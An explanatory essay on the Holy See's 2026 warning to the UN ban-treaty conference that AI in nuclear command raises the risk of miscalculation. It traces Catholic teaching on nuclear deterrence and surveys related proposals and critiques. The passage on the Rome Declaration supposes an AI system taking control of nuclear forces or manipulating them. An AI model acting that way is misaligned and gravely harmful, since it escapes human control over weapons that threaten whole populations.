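# The Holy See's 2026 Warning to the UN on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons

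## What the Holy See said and where it said it

On 30 November 2026 Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis told a United Nations conference in New York that artificial intelligence (AI) was making nuclear weapons more dangerous. He spoke for the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, which has its own diplomats and can join treaties. The conference, which ran until 4 December, was the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW, or the ban treaty). At a review conference, a treaty's members judge how it is working and decide what to do next. The South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo presided, according to *TPNW First Review Conference*, a page from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). The agenda included progress on the Vienna Action Plan, a list of steps the members adopted in 2022.

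El-Kassis spoke in the general exchange of views, where delegations read prepared statements on the issues they consider most important. Statements made there are not binding. News reports followed on 1 December. Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat hails importance of Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* quotes the passage on AI in English. Reed (2026), in *Santa Sé alerta ONU sobre integração de inteligência artificial em armas nucleares*, covers the whole speech. The Brazilian newspaper Gazeta do Povo published that report in Portuguese, so quotations from it must be translated back into English.

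The speaker, El-Kassis, was new to the post. Pope Leo XIV appointed him on 25 July 2026, according to the Holy See, after postings as papal ambassador to Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. El-Kassis was born in Beirut in 1968, trained in both civil and church law, and joined the papal diplomatic service in 2000. His speech stated the Holy See's position as a government rather than a technical finding.

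### Two treaties

The ban treaty forbids its members to develop, test, make, acquire, own or stockpile nuclear weapons. They also may not use or threaten to use them, let another state station them on their soil, or help anyone else do any of these things. The ban on threats matters most for El-Kassis's statement, because a policy of nuclear deterrence is a standing threat, so a member of the treaty cannot have one. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its weapons before joining, or it can join, take them off operational status at once and then destroy them to an agreed timetable. Members must also help victims of nuclear use and testing in their territory and work on cleaning up contaminated land.

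In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt this treaty, and it came into force on 22 January 2021. Catholic Culture reports 70 ratifications. Arete News's *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) notes that none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Those nine are the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so the ban does not currently bind any state that has nuclear weapons.

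The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is older and much larger, and differs in dividing its parties into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (succeeded by Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify this. In exchange, these states get a right to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment by all parties, under Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. In a statement of 5 May 2026, the Holy See called the right to civilian technology "inalienable", the treaty's own word. Article VI sets no deadline, and more than half a century later the five still have their arsenals. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty,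 and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The NPT limits who may have nuclear weapons and puts off the question of abolishing them, while the ban treaty outlaws them for every member on equal terms. The Holy See belongs to both and does not treat them as rivals. In a second statement of 5 May 2026, made during the NPT's review conference, it called the NPT "the cornerstone of the global nuclear non-proliferation regime". The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed final document, according to *Growing concerns after the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) by the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi International.

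### An observer at the UN, a full member of the treaty

El-Kassis is the Holy See's permanent observer. The Holy See has been an observer state in the General Assembly since 6 April 1964. The UN General Assembly's *Participation of the Holy See in the work of the United Nations* (2004) states that the Holy See may speak in debates, reply to others and circulate its own documents, and that it has six seats in the hall. It may not vote or put forward candidates.

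UN membership is separate from treaty membership, however. States join treaties by consent, and the Holy See has joined many, including the NPT and the Geneva Conventions. It is also a full member of the IAEA. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* explains that the Holy See can take part in UN conferences open to "all States", meaning UN members and members of the UN's specialised agencies, because of its agency membership. At these conferences it sits in alphabetical order among the other states, may propose texts, and votes.

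The Holy See voted for the ban treaty in 2017 although it is a UN observer. ICAN's *The Catholic Church and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* lists the Vatican among the 122 states in favour. Paul Gallagher, in effect the Holy See's foreign minister, signed and ratified the treaty in New York on 20 September 2017, the first day any state could do so. ICAN's *Holy See* counts it among the 50 original parties. At the review conference, El-Kassis spoke as the delegate of a member with the same standing as any other.

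### Nuclear command, early warning and deterrence

The part of the speech about AI assumes some knowledge of how nuclear forces work. Nuclear command, short for nuclear command, control and communications, is the system a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold a launch. It includes people (a president, advisers, duty officers, missile and submarine crews) as well as sensors, computers, radio links and written procedures. It must always deliver a valid order, even after a first strike has destroyed half the network, and must never let an invalid order or an accident set off a weapon. Making the system faster and more automatic helps valid orders get through but can make it harder to stop invalid orders and accidents. AI could be used at many points in the system, from sorting sensor data or routing messages to drawing up options for a leader or, at the extreme, deciding whether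 to launch. These uses carry very different risks.

Early warning is the first stage of nuclear command, in which a state uses satellites, radars and analysis to determine whether missiles are on their way. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch. Ground radars detect the missile later, as it rises over the horizon, and provide a second reading from a different kind of instrument. Analysts then decide whether the signals show an attack, a test, a space launch or a fault. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to travel between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine closer in can take under fifteen minutes. Detection, assessment and passing on orders use up part of that time, so a leader who wanted to respond before the missiles landed might have only a few minutes to decide.

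Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. In its simplest form, a government considering a strike compares what it would gain, G, with the damage retaliation would do, C, multiplied by the probability of retaliation, p. Deterrence holds as long as p × C is greater than G. Nuclear weapons make C so large that even a modest p should be enough. But this works only if the attacker actually makes the calculation, and with roughly correct numbers. The defender's weapons must be able to survive a first strike, and the attacker must know that. Each side must also be able to tell the other's exercises from its preparations for war. The threat must also carry a tacit promise that a state which does not attack will not be hit, because a government convinced that missiles are already coming has no reason left to hold back.

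### Arsenals, arms control and the "culture of power"

El-Kassis began by describing the state of the world as a "critical juncture in history". He pointed to two threats to peace: the modernisation and expansion of nuclear arsenals, and the erosion of long-standing arms control agreements, according to Catholic World Report's *Holy See warns UN nuclear ban conference of rising ‘culture of power’* (2026), the English version of Reed's report. The treaty that banned American and Russian land-based intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, and New START, the last treaty to cap the two countries' long-range arsenals, reached its expiry date in February 2026. The Holy See had made a similar complaint to the NPT conference on 29 April 2026, when it said that talk of using nuclear weapons had returned, as had the idea of testing them.

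El-Kassis drew on *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical (a papal teaching letter) on AI that Pope Leo XIV signed on 15 May 2026 and released ten days later. The encyclical warns of a "culture of power", its term for politics that bases decisions on the ability to dominate and puts the common good second. El-Kassis applied the phrase to nuclear weapons, saying that "the pursuit of security through the threat of catastrophic destruction" exposes humanity to unacceptable risks.

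Catholic Culture quotes only the second half of that sentence, beginning at the word "threat", which makes it look like a warning that destruction threatens us. The full sentence, as Reed gives it, is a sharper accusation, because its subject is the pursuit of security through threats, which is deterrence itself. This criticism comes before the speech turns to AI.

### The three claims about AI

El-Kassis then said that the growing use of AI in nuclear weapons systems makes these dangers worse, and he singled out nuclear command. He does not allege in the passage that any state has given software the power to launch. Three separate claims follow, and any one of them could be true while the others were false.

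He said that "the speed, opacity and unpredictability of AI-driven processes" raise the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation. A miscalculation here is a decision based on a misreading of the other side, such as mistaking an exercise for an attack. Unintended escalation is a conflict growing more violent without anyone choosing it. A fast system can act, or prompt people to act, before anyone catches its mistake. If the system is opaque, an officer who sees "attack likely" on a screen cannot find out why the software reached that result. An unpredictable system may do well in every test and then fail in a situation unlike those it was built for, and most nuclear crises would be like that because they are so rare. Since the claim is about probabilities, assessing it requires a comparison with the error rate of the people and older computers that AI would assist or replace.

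El-Kassis makes a more cautious claim about time, that AI is "potentially" reducing the time available for "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". The concern is the quality of control as well as whether a human is present. A president may keep sole authority to launch but, with two minutes and a machine's recommendation, do little more than agree. "Self-aware" is an unusual word here, since diplomats more often speak of "meaningful" human control. El-Kassis seems to be asking for someone who understands what they are doing and knows that they are the one doing it. Whether AI does shorten the time is a factual question. It could lengthen it, since software that sorts sensor data faster might leave a leader more minutes to think.

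El-Kassis presented a concern about deterrence as more fundamental. He said that these developments call into question the assumptions of "rational calculation, predictability and verification" on which deterrence rests, and so expose its "inherent fragility". Rational calculation is the sum described above, and predictability is each side's ability to foresee what the other will do. Verification means checking what weapons a rival really has. It belongs mainly to arms control, and the superpowers deterred each other for years before they had any agreed inspections. It is still relevant to deterrence, because inspectors can count missiles in silos, but nobody has a comparable way to check what software a rival has put into its command system. The verb "expose" implies that deterrence was already fragile and that AI only reveals this. Someone who thinks deterrence is basically sound could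 accept every fact in the passage and conclude only that nuclear-armed states should be careful with AI.

El-Kassis offered no data for these claims and cited no incident, error rate or named system in the passage. That is normal for a short diplomatic statement, but the claims need evidence from elsewhere.

They were not new either. In October 2025, before El-Kassis held the post, the Holy See had told a UN meeting that putting emerging technologies into nuclear weapons brings "an unprecedented level of uncertainty". El-Kassis himself made many of the same points on 29 September 2026, as Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat rues AI integration into nuclear weapons amid rising rhetoric* reported. He treated the compression of decision time as a fact then, and said that AI "may" increase the risk of escalation and miscalculation. By the end of November he was stating the increase in risk flatly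 and was tentative about the loss of time instead. Neither passage explains the switch, which is probably a matter of drafting, but it suggests that the exact strength of each claim should not carry much weight. His criticism of deterrence also developed over the autumn. Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat expresses ‘profound concern’ about nuclear landscape* reports him telling a UN committee in October that AI and other developments expose deterrence's "flawed logic", without the list of assumptions that he added in November.

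### The ban treaty and the powers outside it

After discussing AI, El-Kassis returned to the treaty under review, whose significance he said "cannot be overstated". He praised it for putting the God-given dignity of the human person at the centre of its aims by recognising the effects of nuclear use and testing on people and the environment. He also said it complements the rest of the disarmament system, particularly Article VI of the NPT. The reasoning is that Article VI obliges states to negotiate disarmament measures without specifying them, and a treaty prohibiting the weapons is one such measure.

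The Holy See had set out a more technical version three years earlier in its *Statement at the Second Meeting of States Parties* (2023), where it argued that the ban treaty also strengthens the NPT's inspections. Some states have voluntarily accepted stricter IAEA rules than the NPT requires, such as the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The ban treaty obliges any member that had those rules in place when the treaty came into force to keep them.

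El-Kassis then conceded the treaty's limits, citing Pope Leo's judgement that it is a milestone but risks remaining "largely symbolic" unless the main nuclear powers take part (the wording is translated from Reed's report in Portuguese). This limit matters especially for the warning about AI, because the ban treaty's members have no nuclear weapons and no nuclear command systems to which AI could be added. Only the nine nuclear-armed governments could act on the warning, and none of them has joined the treaty.

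El-Kassis closed by asking the treaty's members to uphold the moral duty to protect the right to life. He hoped that the week would renew their commitment to a world without nuclear weapons, one based on dialogue, mutual trust and fraternity instead of the threat of mutual destruction. As Reed reports it, the appeal contained no separate request about AI. The remedy El-Kassis proposed to the conference for AI in nuclear command was to eliminate nuclear weapons. In October he had also repeated the Holy See's call for a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

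## The Holy See's case against nuclear deterrence

Popes have called for a ban on nuclear weapons since 1963, but they began condemning deterrence much later. In 1982 John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence could be morally acceptable under certain conditions, and no pope condemned the mere possession of nuclear weapons until 2017. El-Kassis's warning about AI is the latest addition to the Holy See's case, and it takes much of its language from an encyclical that discusses nuclear weapons and military AI separately.

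### Conditional acceptance

John XXIII published *Pacem in Terris* ("Peace on Earth") in April 1963, less than six months after the Cuban missile crisis. It was the first time the Vatican had officially addressed everyone of goodwill and not only Catholics, according to the Berkley Center's *Pacem in Terris and a World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). John wrote that justice, reason and humanity "urgently demand" an end to the arms race, equal and simultaneous cuts in stockpiles, and a ban on nuclear weapons. He granted that the weapons' "monstrous power" acted as a deterrent, but he warned that continued testing could endanger life on earth and feared that a war nobody wanted might start by chance.

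The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops that ended in 1965, took a similar position. It acknowledged that deterrence gave the world "peace of a sort". Nebel and Giudetti's *Introduction to Texts of the Catholic Church* (2020) explains that the bishops did not regard deterrence as a true path to peace, because growing arsenals made nuclear war more likely.

The clearest approval of deterrence came in June 1982, at a UN General Assembly special session on disarmament. John Paul II (1982) wrote in *Message to the General Assembly of the United Nations* that deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable". Cardinal Agostino Casaroli read the message in French to an almost empty press gallery, according to Crisis Magazine's *The Pope, the Press, and Nuclear Deterrence*.

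John Paul attached three conditions to this approval in the same sentence. It applied "in current conditions", meaning those of the Cold War. Deterrence had to be "based on balance", which ruled out seeking superiority, and it had to be a step towards progressive disarmament, not an end in itself. He called even this a "minimum" that was always exposed to "the real danger of explosion".

Elsewhere in the message he doubted that the balance would last, because each side wants a small margin of safety over the other and the search for balance easily turns into a race. He also warned against counting weapons while ignoring their quality, since new technology was "one of the essential elements in the arms race". That passage is the closest the 1982 text comes to the present argument about AI.

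In a 1983 pastoral letter, the American bishops applied the pope's conditions to their own government's weapons. They held that using nuclear weapons could not be justified, because the destruction would be massive and indiscriminate, but that possessing them to deter others from using theirs could be tolerated for a time. A deterrent works only if the other side believes the threat, and the surest way to be believed is to be ready to carry it out. A government that followed the bishops would therefore have to either prepare to do something it considered wrong or bluff.

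### How the conditions lapsed

John Paul himself was more critical in the Holy See's 1988 message to another UN disarmament session, where he described the balance of terror as security with "a far too high risk level". In 1998 a group of 75 U.S. Catholic bishops revisited the 1983 letter's "strictly conditioned moral acceptance" of deterrence. One of its conditions was that deterrence be only an interim policy. The Cold War had been over for years and the United States still planned to rely on nuclear weapons indefinitely, so these bishops concluded that the acceptance no longer held.

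Francis, who became pope in 2013, went further. In March 2017 he told the conference negotiating the ban treaty that the total elimination of nuclear weapons was "a moral and humanitarian imperative". The Holy See ratified the treaty that September, on the first day it could. Ratification required no military changes, since the Holy See has no nuclear weapons to give up and belongs to no nuclear alliance. Seven weeks later, at a Vatican conference on disarmament, Francis said that the threat to use nuclear weapons, "as well as their very possession, is to be firmly condemned". He condemned possession again in Hiroshima in November 2019, calling it immoral.

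When Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons in 2017, he cited the risk that one could go off through "error of any kind". On the flight home from Japan in 2019, he again mentioned accidents, along with the possibility that a government leader might go mad. AI would strengthen this objection if it made errors in nuclear command more likely, as El-Kassis says it does.

The change since 1982 has two possible explanations. One is that the principle stayed the same, but John Paul had allowed deterrence only as a step towards disarmament, and his permission lapsed when disarmament stalled. The other is that Francis rejected the principle because no conditions could justify threatening to kill whole populations. Under the first explanation, deterrence could in theory become permissible again, and evidence that AI makes it riskier or safer would affect the moral judgment. Under the second,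 deterrence would still be wrong even if AI made early warning perfect.

The Holy See has argued against nuclear deterrence on both moral and strategic grounds, though only the strategic argument depends on data. In a statement of 21 October 2025, its delegation called reliance on mutual annihilation "both morally indefensible and strategically unsustainable".

### Chapter five of *Magnifica Humanitas*

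Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas* in person, with AI experts beside him. The encyclical is 82 pages long, according to Catholic News Service's *Encyclical*, and most of it concerns AI in civilian life. Chapter five is about war.

The Holy See's statement of 1 September 2026 quotes paragraph 188 of the chapter, where Leo explains how the culture of power grows. He says that states normalise war, seek ever more military power, exploit the weakness of international institutions and feed "a false realism that insists that there is no alternative".

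In paragraph 194, on nuclear arsenals, Leo calls it an "erroneous belief" that deterrence is "an indispensable prerequisite for security" (quoted in Cusimano Love, 2026, *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*). Someone could accept this and still think that deterrence has prevented attacks, or that a state should keep its weapons until something better is in place. The "largely symbolic" warning about the ban treaty that El-Kassis cited also comes from this paragraph. Its tone is cooler than that of the Holy See's diplomats, who had called the treaty "a beacon of hope and progress" in an earlier UN statement.

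In paragraph 204 Leo describes deterrence as "increasingly fragile", which suggests that it was once less fragile. El-Kassis's phrase "inherent fragility" makes the broader claim that deterrence is fragile by nature. El-Kassis may not have intended a difference, but the two phrases match the two ways of understanding the change since 1982.

In paragraph 205, Leo disputes the charge that peace is utopian and again criticizes the "false realism" of people who think conflict inevitable. Cusimano Love reports that the encyclical gives examples of peaceful methods that worked, including the rebuilding of Europe after the Second World War, the United Nations, the American civil rights movement and the struggle against apartheid. These examples show that negotiation and non-violent pressure can achieve a great deal, but they are weaker evidence that states can do without deterrence. Western Europe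 rebuilt itself under American nuclear protection, and the campaigns against segregation and apartheid were not attempts to prevent a foreign attack.

Cusimano Love sees "no daylight" between Leo and Francis on deterrence. She teaches international relations at the Catholic University of America and advises the Holy See's mission to the UN, so she knows its thinking well but is not a detached observer. Part of her argument is that council documents and papal encyclicals outrank a letter from one country's bishops, so she regards the American bishops' 1983 letter as lower-level teaching that is now out of date.

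Her ranking, however, creates a difficulty for the condemnation of possession, which she attributes to *Fratelli Tutti*, Francis's 2020 encyclical. There Francis calls for the total elimination of nuclear weapons and doubts that deterrence can meet modern threats, but his explicit statement that possession is immoral comes from his speeches. John Paul's acceptance of deterrence likewise came in a message to the UN rather than an encyclical. At the highest level, the teaching therefore calls for abolition and rejects the idea that security depends on deterrence. The explicit condemnation of every state that owns a nuclear weapon has less formal weight, although it would disappear only if one pope openly disagreed with another.

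### AI weapons in the encyclical

Leo discusses AI in weapons in paragraphs 197 to 200. He requires that its development and use in war meet "the most rigorous ethical constraints", partly to avoid an arms race. This is because, he argues in paragraph 198, AI lowers the threshold for violence by making conflict faster and more impersonal, and turns defence into "threat prediction" and victims into data. He concludes that people may not hand over "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems and that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable".

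A defender traditionally responds to something an attacker has done or is visibly about to do. Threat prediction software, which estimates who will attack next, gives the defender a reason to strike earlier, based on a probability. If the estimate is wrong, the victim had done nothing, and nobody may ever discover the mistake, because nobody can see what would have happened without the strike.

Cusimano Love summarises the three requirements in paragraph 200. Responsibility must be traceable to people and cannot be "collapsed into 'the machine'". Whoever uses force must keep it under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". States must build a shared international framework to restrain the technological arms race.

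Leo's requirement of human control goes further than Francis's position. Francis said in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). A military could satisfy that rule by having an officer press a button whenever the software recommends a strike, but Leo's wording rules this out.

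### How the UN speech combined the two subjects

Leo discusses nuclear weapons in paragraph 194 without mentioning AI, and AI weapons in paragraphs 197 to 200 without mentioning nuclear command. His rule against delegating lethal and irreversible decisions covers a nuclear launch by implication, but he does not discuss early warning, launch procedures or how many minutes a president would have to decide.

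At the launch of the encyclical, he did connect the two subjects, by analogy. Cusimano Love quotes him saying that AI "needs to be disarmed", and that the Church had long worked for nuclear disarmament because every great technical power needs moral judgement and public control. He meant that AI should be freed from competition for military or commercial dominance. The analogy treats AI and nuclear weapons as separate dangerous technologies and does not cover what happens when a state puts AI into its nuclear weapons.

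El-Kassis took that further step by applying the phrase "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" to nuclear command and setting it beside the criticism of deterrence. The phrase comes word for word from paragraph 200, where Leo applies it to lethal force in general.

Leo uses the phrase to state a moral rule, that force must remain under this kind of control. El-Kassis uses it to predict that AI may leave too little time for such control. Measuring how long decisions take could support or undermine the prediction, but it could not refute the moral rule. The encyclical's authority therefore does not extend to El-Kassis's claim about time.

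Human control could help make the use of most weapons acceptable, but the Holy See recognises no acceptable use of nuclear weapons. It would therefore consider a launch wrong even if a calm and fully informed president ordered it. Better human control would lower the risk of an accidental war but would not address the Holy See's main objection. This may be why El-Kassis asked for abolition and did not propose rules for AI in nuclear command.

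### Other statements on AI and nuclear weapons

The combination predates the encyclical. When the Holy See addressed the ban treaty's members in November 2023, its delegate did not mention AI. The closest he came was repeating Francis's warning against a "technocratic mentality" in which science advances without an advance in human responsibility. Most of the speech concerned the victims of nuclear use and testing, and the need for an "ethic of disarmament" to accompany the treaty.

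The Holy See's statement of 21 October 2025 called the integration of AI, autonomous systems and cyber technologies into nuclear command "even more concerning" than nuclear threats and growing arsenals. At the NPT review conference in April 2026, a month before the encyclical came out, the Holy See linked deterrence, modernised arsenals and military AI to the danger of catastrophic miscalculation, according to Abouna's *Holy See warns nuclear deterrence heightens global risk* (2026). Leo's diplomats had therefore been connecting AI and nuclear weapons for months before the encyclical, which discussed the two separately but gave the diplomats vocabulary for describing the connection.

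Holy See diplomats began to use the idea of a culture of power in nuclear diplomacy by the autumn. On 1 September 2026 the Holy See told a working group of the nuclear ban treaty that the logic of this culture was "particularly pertinent in the nuclear field". It referred to "rapidly evolving technologies" in weapons systems but did not name AI. On 29 September El-Kassis called the integration of AI into nuclear systems "an additional layer of risk", as Catholic Culture reported. In October he said the logic of deterrence was flawed because a system built on a credible threat of catastrophe "is vulnerable to escalation and miscalculation", as quoted by Catholic Culture. In both statements AI aggravates a danger that exists without it. The November speech combined the culture of power, AI in nuclear command and the attack on deterrence, each of which El-Kassis or his colleagues had used before.

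The Holy See developed a more specific position on autonomous weapons alongside its case against nuclear deterrence. In February 2026 Pacho, its representative at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, called for a moratorium on developing and using these weapons, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026). Pacho argued that when machines become the combatants, moral judgement and the burden of responsibility disappear, which makes it easier to start a war.

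In November the Holy See submitted a position paper to a UN conference on conventional weapons in Geneva, which ended ten days before El-Kassis spoke in New York. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that in the paper the Holy See repeats the call for a moratorium and asks for a clear prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people or can be expected to kill people by accident. One section is titled "The imperative of effective and self-aware human agency", which is close to the wording of paragraph 200.

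The paper also warns that "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could set off a rapid escalation that nobody can control, a point El-Kassis left out of his speech. If both sides' software treated fast movement as a threat and moved forces in response, each program would react to the other's reaction. The crisis could grow before any officer had decided anything, even if both programs were working exactly as intended. The paper makes this point about autonomous weapons. Whether the same thing could happen in nuclear command depends on how much the command systems do without waiting for a person.

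### The Rome Declaration

The most detailed Catholic-linked proposals on AI and nuclear weapons come from outside the Holy See's diplomacy. About 200 Nobel laureates, AI experts, former heads of state and Catholic prelates met from 14 to 16 July 2026, mostly at the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo. Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* lists a foundation led by Cardinal Silvano Tomasi, a retired Vatican diplomat, among the organisers. According to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026), the Vatican hosted the meeting and the organisers presented it as an outgrowth of the encyclical. The Rome Declaration is the participants' own statement and does not bind the Holy See.

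The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), usually known as the Rome Declaration, includes demands that El-Kassis's speech does not. The participants wrote that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and they called for a treaty against "the reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. "Reckless" is a compromise because it permits uses that a government considers careful, and the text does not define the term.

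They also asked nuclear-armed states to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are searches for ways an intruder or an AI system could take control of nuclear forces or manipulate them. They asked states to lower alert levels, extend the time for decisions and give up launch on warning, the practice of firing before incoming missiles have landed. These steps would help even if no government ever put AI into nuclear command, because they reduce the pressure to decide within minutes.

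The participants also wanted disarmament, through negotiations "within an agreed and time-bound framework", and cited both the NPT and the ban treaty. They considered limits on AI now compatible with abolition later. Their concerns about AI extended beyond nuclear command to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, false information during a crisis and the speed of AI development in general. They asked governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown possible.

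Cardinal Baldassare Reina, who runs the diocese of Rome on the pope's behalf, praised the text and said that no machine or algorithm can be "at the center of decisions upon which the survival of humanity depends". His endorsement suggests that senior churchmen do not object in principle to interim rules on AI.

### A Catholic case for military AI

Some Catholics accept much of Leo's moral argument but reject the policy they think follows from it. *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI* (Albert, 2026) is the fullest example. Craig Albert directs graduate programmes in intelligence and security at Augusta University in the United States and converted to Catholicism more than twenty years ago. He agrees with Leo that people must never hand lethal decisions to machines. But he points out that autonomous weapons are only one kind of military AI, and that banning them leaves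 open whether armies may use AI to help people decide.

He thinks they should, for two reasons. First, AI could reduce the number of innocent people killed by identifying targets more accurately or detecting that civilians have just walked up to a military target. Second, hostile states will use AI without restraint whatever democracies do, so if democracies abstain, the vulnerable people Leo wants to protect will be in more danger.

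On his first reason, Albert admits that there is not enough evidence that AI reduces destruction and civilian deaths, and he writes that the wars in Gaza and Iran lend weight to the pope's warning. His argument is also about conventional targeting, and he does not discuss nuclear weapons. The benefit he hopes for, more precise strikes, would matter little with a weapon that can destroy a city. A closer nuclear equivalent would be AI that prevents a false alarm.

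His second reason does apply to nuclear weapons, since a government may fear that a rival with faster software will gain an advantage in a crisis. Leo would call this false realism, but that is a weak answer unless he can show an alternative. A state that trusts its weapons to survive a first strike has one, because it can wait. Waiting is harder for a state without that confidence.

Albert's argument also supports one of El-Kassis's claims. He writes that human oversight means little when people are "mechanically rubber-stamping approval due to intense time pressure", and that a person who approves a strike at the end of a long process will struggle to spot an error made near the beginning. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define them. Albert is alarmed by reports that a revised American targeting doctrine envisages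 systems in which AI, rather than a person as before, starts an action and people monitor it.

He proposes five legally binding guardrails. People must keep meaningful control of the AI system, and its decisions must leave a record that shows who was responsible. Testing must be rigorous, lawyers must review the system, and democratic institutions must oversee its use. He says Congress should withhold money from AI programmes that don't meet these requirements, and the United States should make similar standards a condition of joint operations and intelligence sharing with its partners.

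How far this differs from Leo's own view depends on the paragraph. The demand for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" in paragraph 197 makes sense only if some military AI will exist, and Albert sees a "narrow door" there. But in paragraph 110, Leo writes that "merely regulating" AI is not enough. Albert accepts that Leo may want development to stop, and respectfully disagrees if so.

Several of the guardrails would be harder to meet in nuclear command. An army can test targeting software on thousands of past cases, but there has never been a nuclear missile attack, so there are no real examples to learn from. Auditors can find the cause of a mistaken air strike and prevent the next one, but after a mistaken nuclear launch their findings would come too late.

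### Is just war theory "outdated"?

Paragraph 192, on just war theory, has caused more argument among Catholics than anything Leo wrote about AI weapons. The theory is the traditional set of tests for when and how a state may fight. A legitimate authority may go to war only to defend against grave and certain aggression, after peaceful means have failed, with a serious chance of success, and without causing greater evils than it prevents. During the war, soldiers must spare civilians and use no more force than they need. Leo wrote that this theory has too often served to justify any kind of war and "is now outdated". He added that this was "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense".

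The timing made the Holy See's argument political, because the Trump administration had recently appealed to just war theory and Leo had clashed with the administration over the war in Iran, as Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026) noted. Cusimano Love writes that Vice President Vance had invoked St Augustine, an early source of the theory, to defend the American attacks. Leo once led the Augustinian order and has studied Augustine's work.

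Critics objected that just war theory restrains governments at least as much as it excuses them. *Pope Leo, AI, and Just War Theory* (2026), an article in the conservative American outlet The Daily Signal, calls the rules on sparing civilians and limiting force "disciplines that preserve the distinction between force and savagery". The Patriot Post (2026), a partisan site, used the Iran war as an example. Christians had questioned the strikes on just war grounds, asking whether they were a last resort when mediators in Oman still saw a diplomatic way out, and whether the president had the authority to order them. Albert agrees with Leo that better tools for peace exist, but objects that aggressors exist too, and that fighting them sometimes does less harm than refusing to fight.

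Cusimano Love answers "Not exactly" to headlines saying that Leo had overturned the tradition. She argues that the main Catholic tradition seeks a just peace by preventing and ending wars, and that just war theory was always a minority position meant to limit violence. She counts 67 mentions of peace in the encyclical and one of just war. Leo keeps the exception for self-defence, which she thinks covers Ukraine's resistance to Russia, and he calls for stronger protection of civilians, as just war theory does.

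In the Vatican News editorial *A timely but neglected encyclical*, Tornielli (2023) had already interpreted *Pacem in Terris* as the end of the doctrine. This helps explain why Leo speaks of the need to "reaffirm" that the theory is outdated.

The exception for self-defence, however, preserves much of just war theory. In The Tablet's *Just war in the age of AI* (2026), Tobias Winright and four co-authors argue that calling the theory outdated does not remove the need to ask when self-defence permits armed force. Any answer has to cover who may order the defence, how certain the attack must be and how much force is too much, which are all tests from just war theory.

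The dispute changes little about the use of nuclear weapons. A weapon that destroys a city kills civilians and soldiers alike, so its use fails the traditional tests whoever gives the order, and the American bishops condemned it on those grounds in 1983. Deterrence is a harder case because its purpose is to prevent the weapons from being used. A Catholic who still applies the test of greater and lesser evils can ask whether deterrence prevents more harm than it risks, much as John Paul II did in 1982. Evidence about how AI affects the risk of accidental war could decide the matter for that person.

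## The ban treaty states' case

A government can join the ban treaty without holding any view on just war or on what John Paul II meant in 1982. The treaty's members argue mainly from consequences. They say a nuclear explosion would do harm that no state could treat or contain, much of it to countries with no part in the war, and that some chance of an explosion will remain as long as the weapons exist. They recently added that AI could raise that chance.

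### The harm

Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist, made the medical case to the conference on 3 December, speaking for International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW, 2026). She began with her profession's rule that doctors have to prevent what they cannot cure.

By the end of 1945, the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed up to 200,000 people. Military planners today would call weapons of that size "tactical". The Hiroshima bomb destroyed 42 of the city's 45 hospitals, and about 900 doctors, nurses, professors, students and patients died at once at the university hospital in Nagasaki. So a nuclear weapon also destroys most of the help its victims would need, and Juva concluded that no health system could respond meaningfully to even one detonation. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of deterrence, and it holds whether the launch was deliberate or a mistake.

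Her figures for long-term harm are less certain. She attributed about one million excess cancer deaths to the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945. Researchers can't distinguish these deaths from other cancer deaths, so they usually estimate the number by multiplying the whole population's radiation dose by a risk per unit of dose, which they take largely from survivors of the two bombings. The total therefore depends on whether very small doses carry a proportionately small risk, as most regulators assume, or none. The harm to people who lived near the test sites, many of them Indigenous, is easier to establish because their doses were much higher.

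Juva also said that a war using a fraction of today's weapons would cause a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight, harvests would fail and billions of people would face famine. Within two years, by her account, over 95 percent of Finns would be undernourished. This part of the argument matters most to the treaty's politics because it gives a state thousands of kilometres from any target a direct interest in other countries' arsenals. It is also the most disputed part, because the cooling depends on how much soot rises above the rain clouds. In 2018, modellers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calculated that a regional war would send far less soot that high than earlier teams had found.

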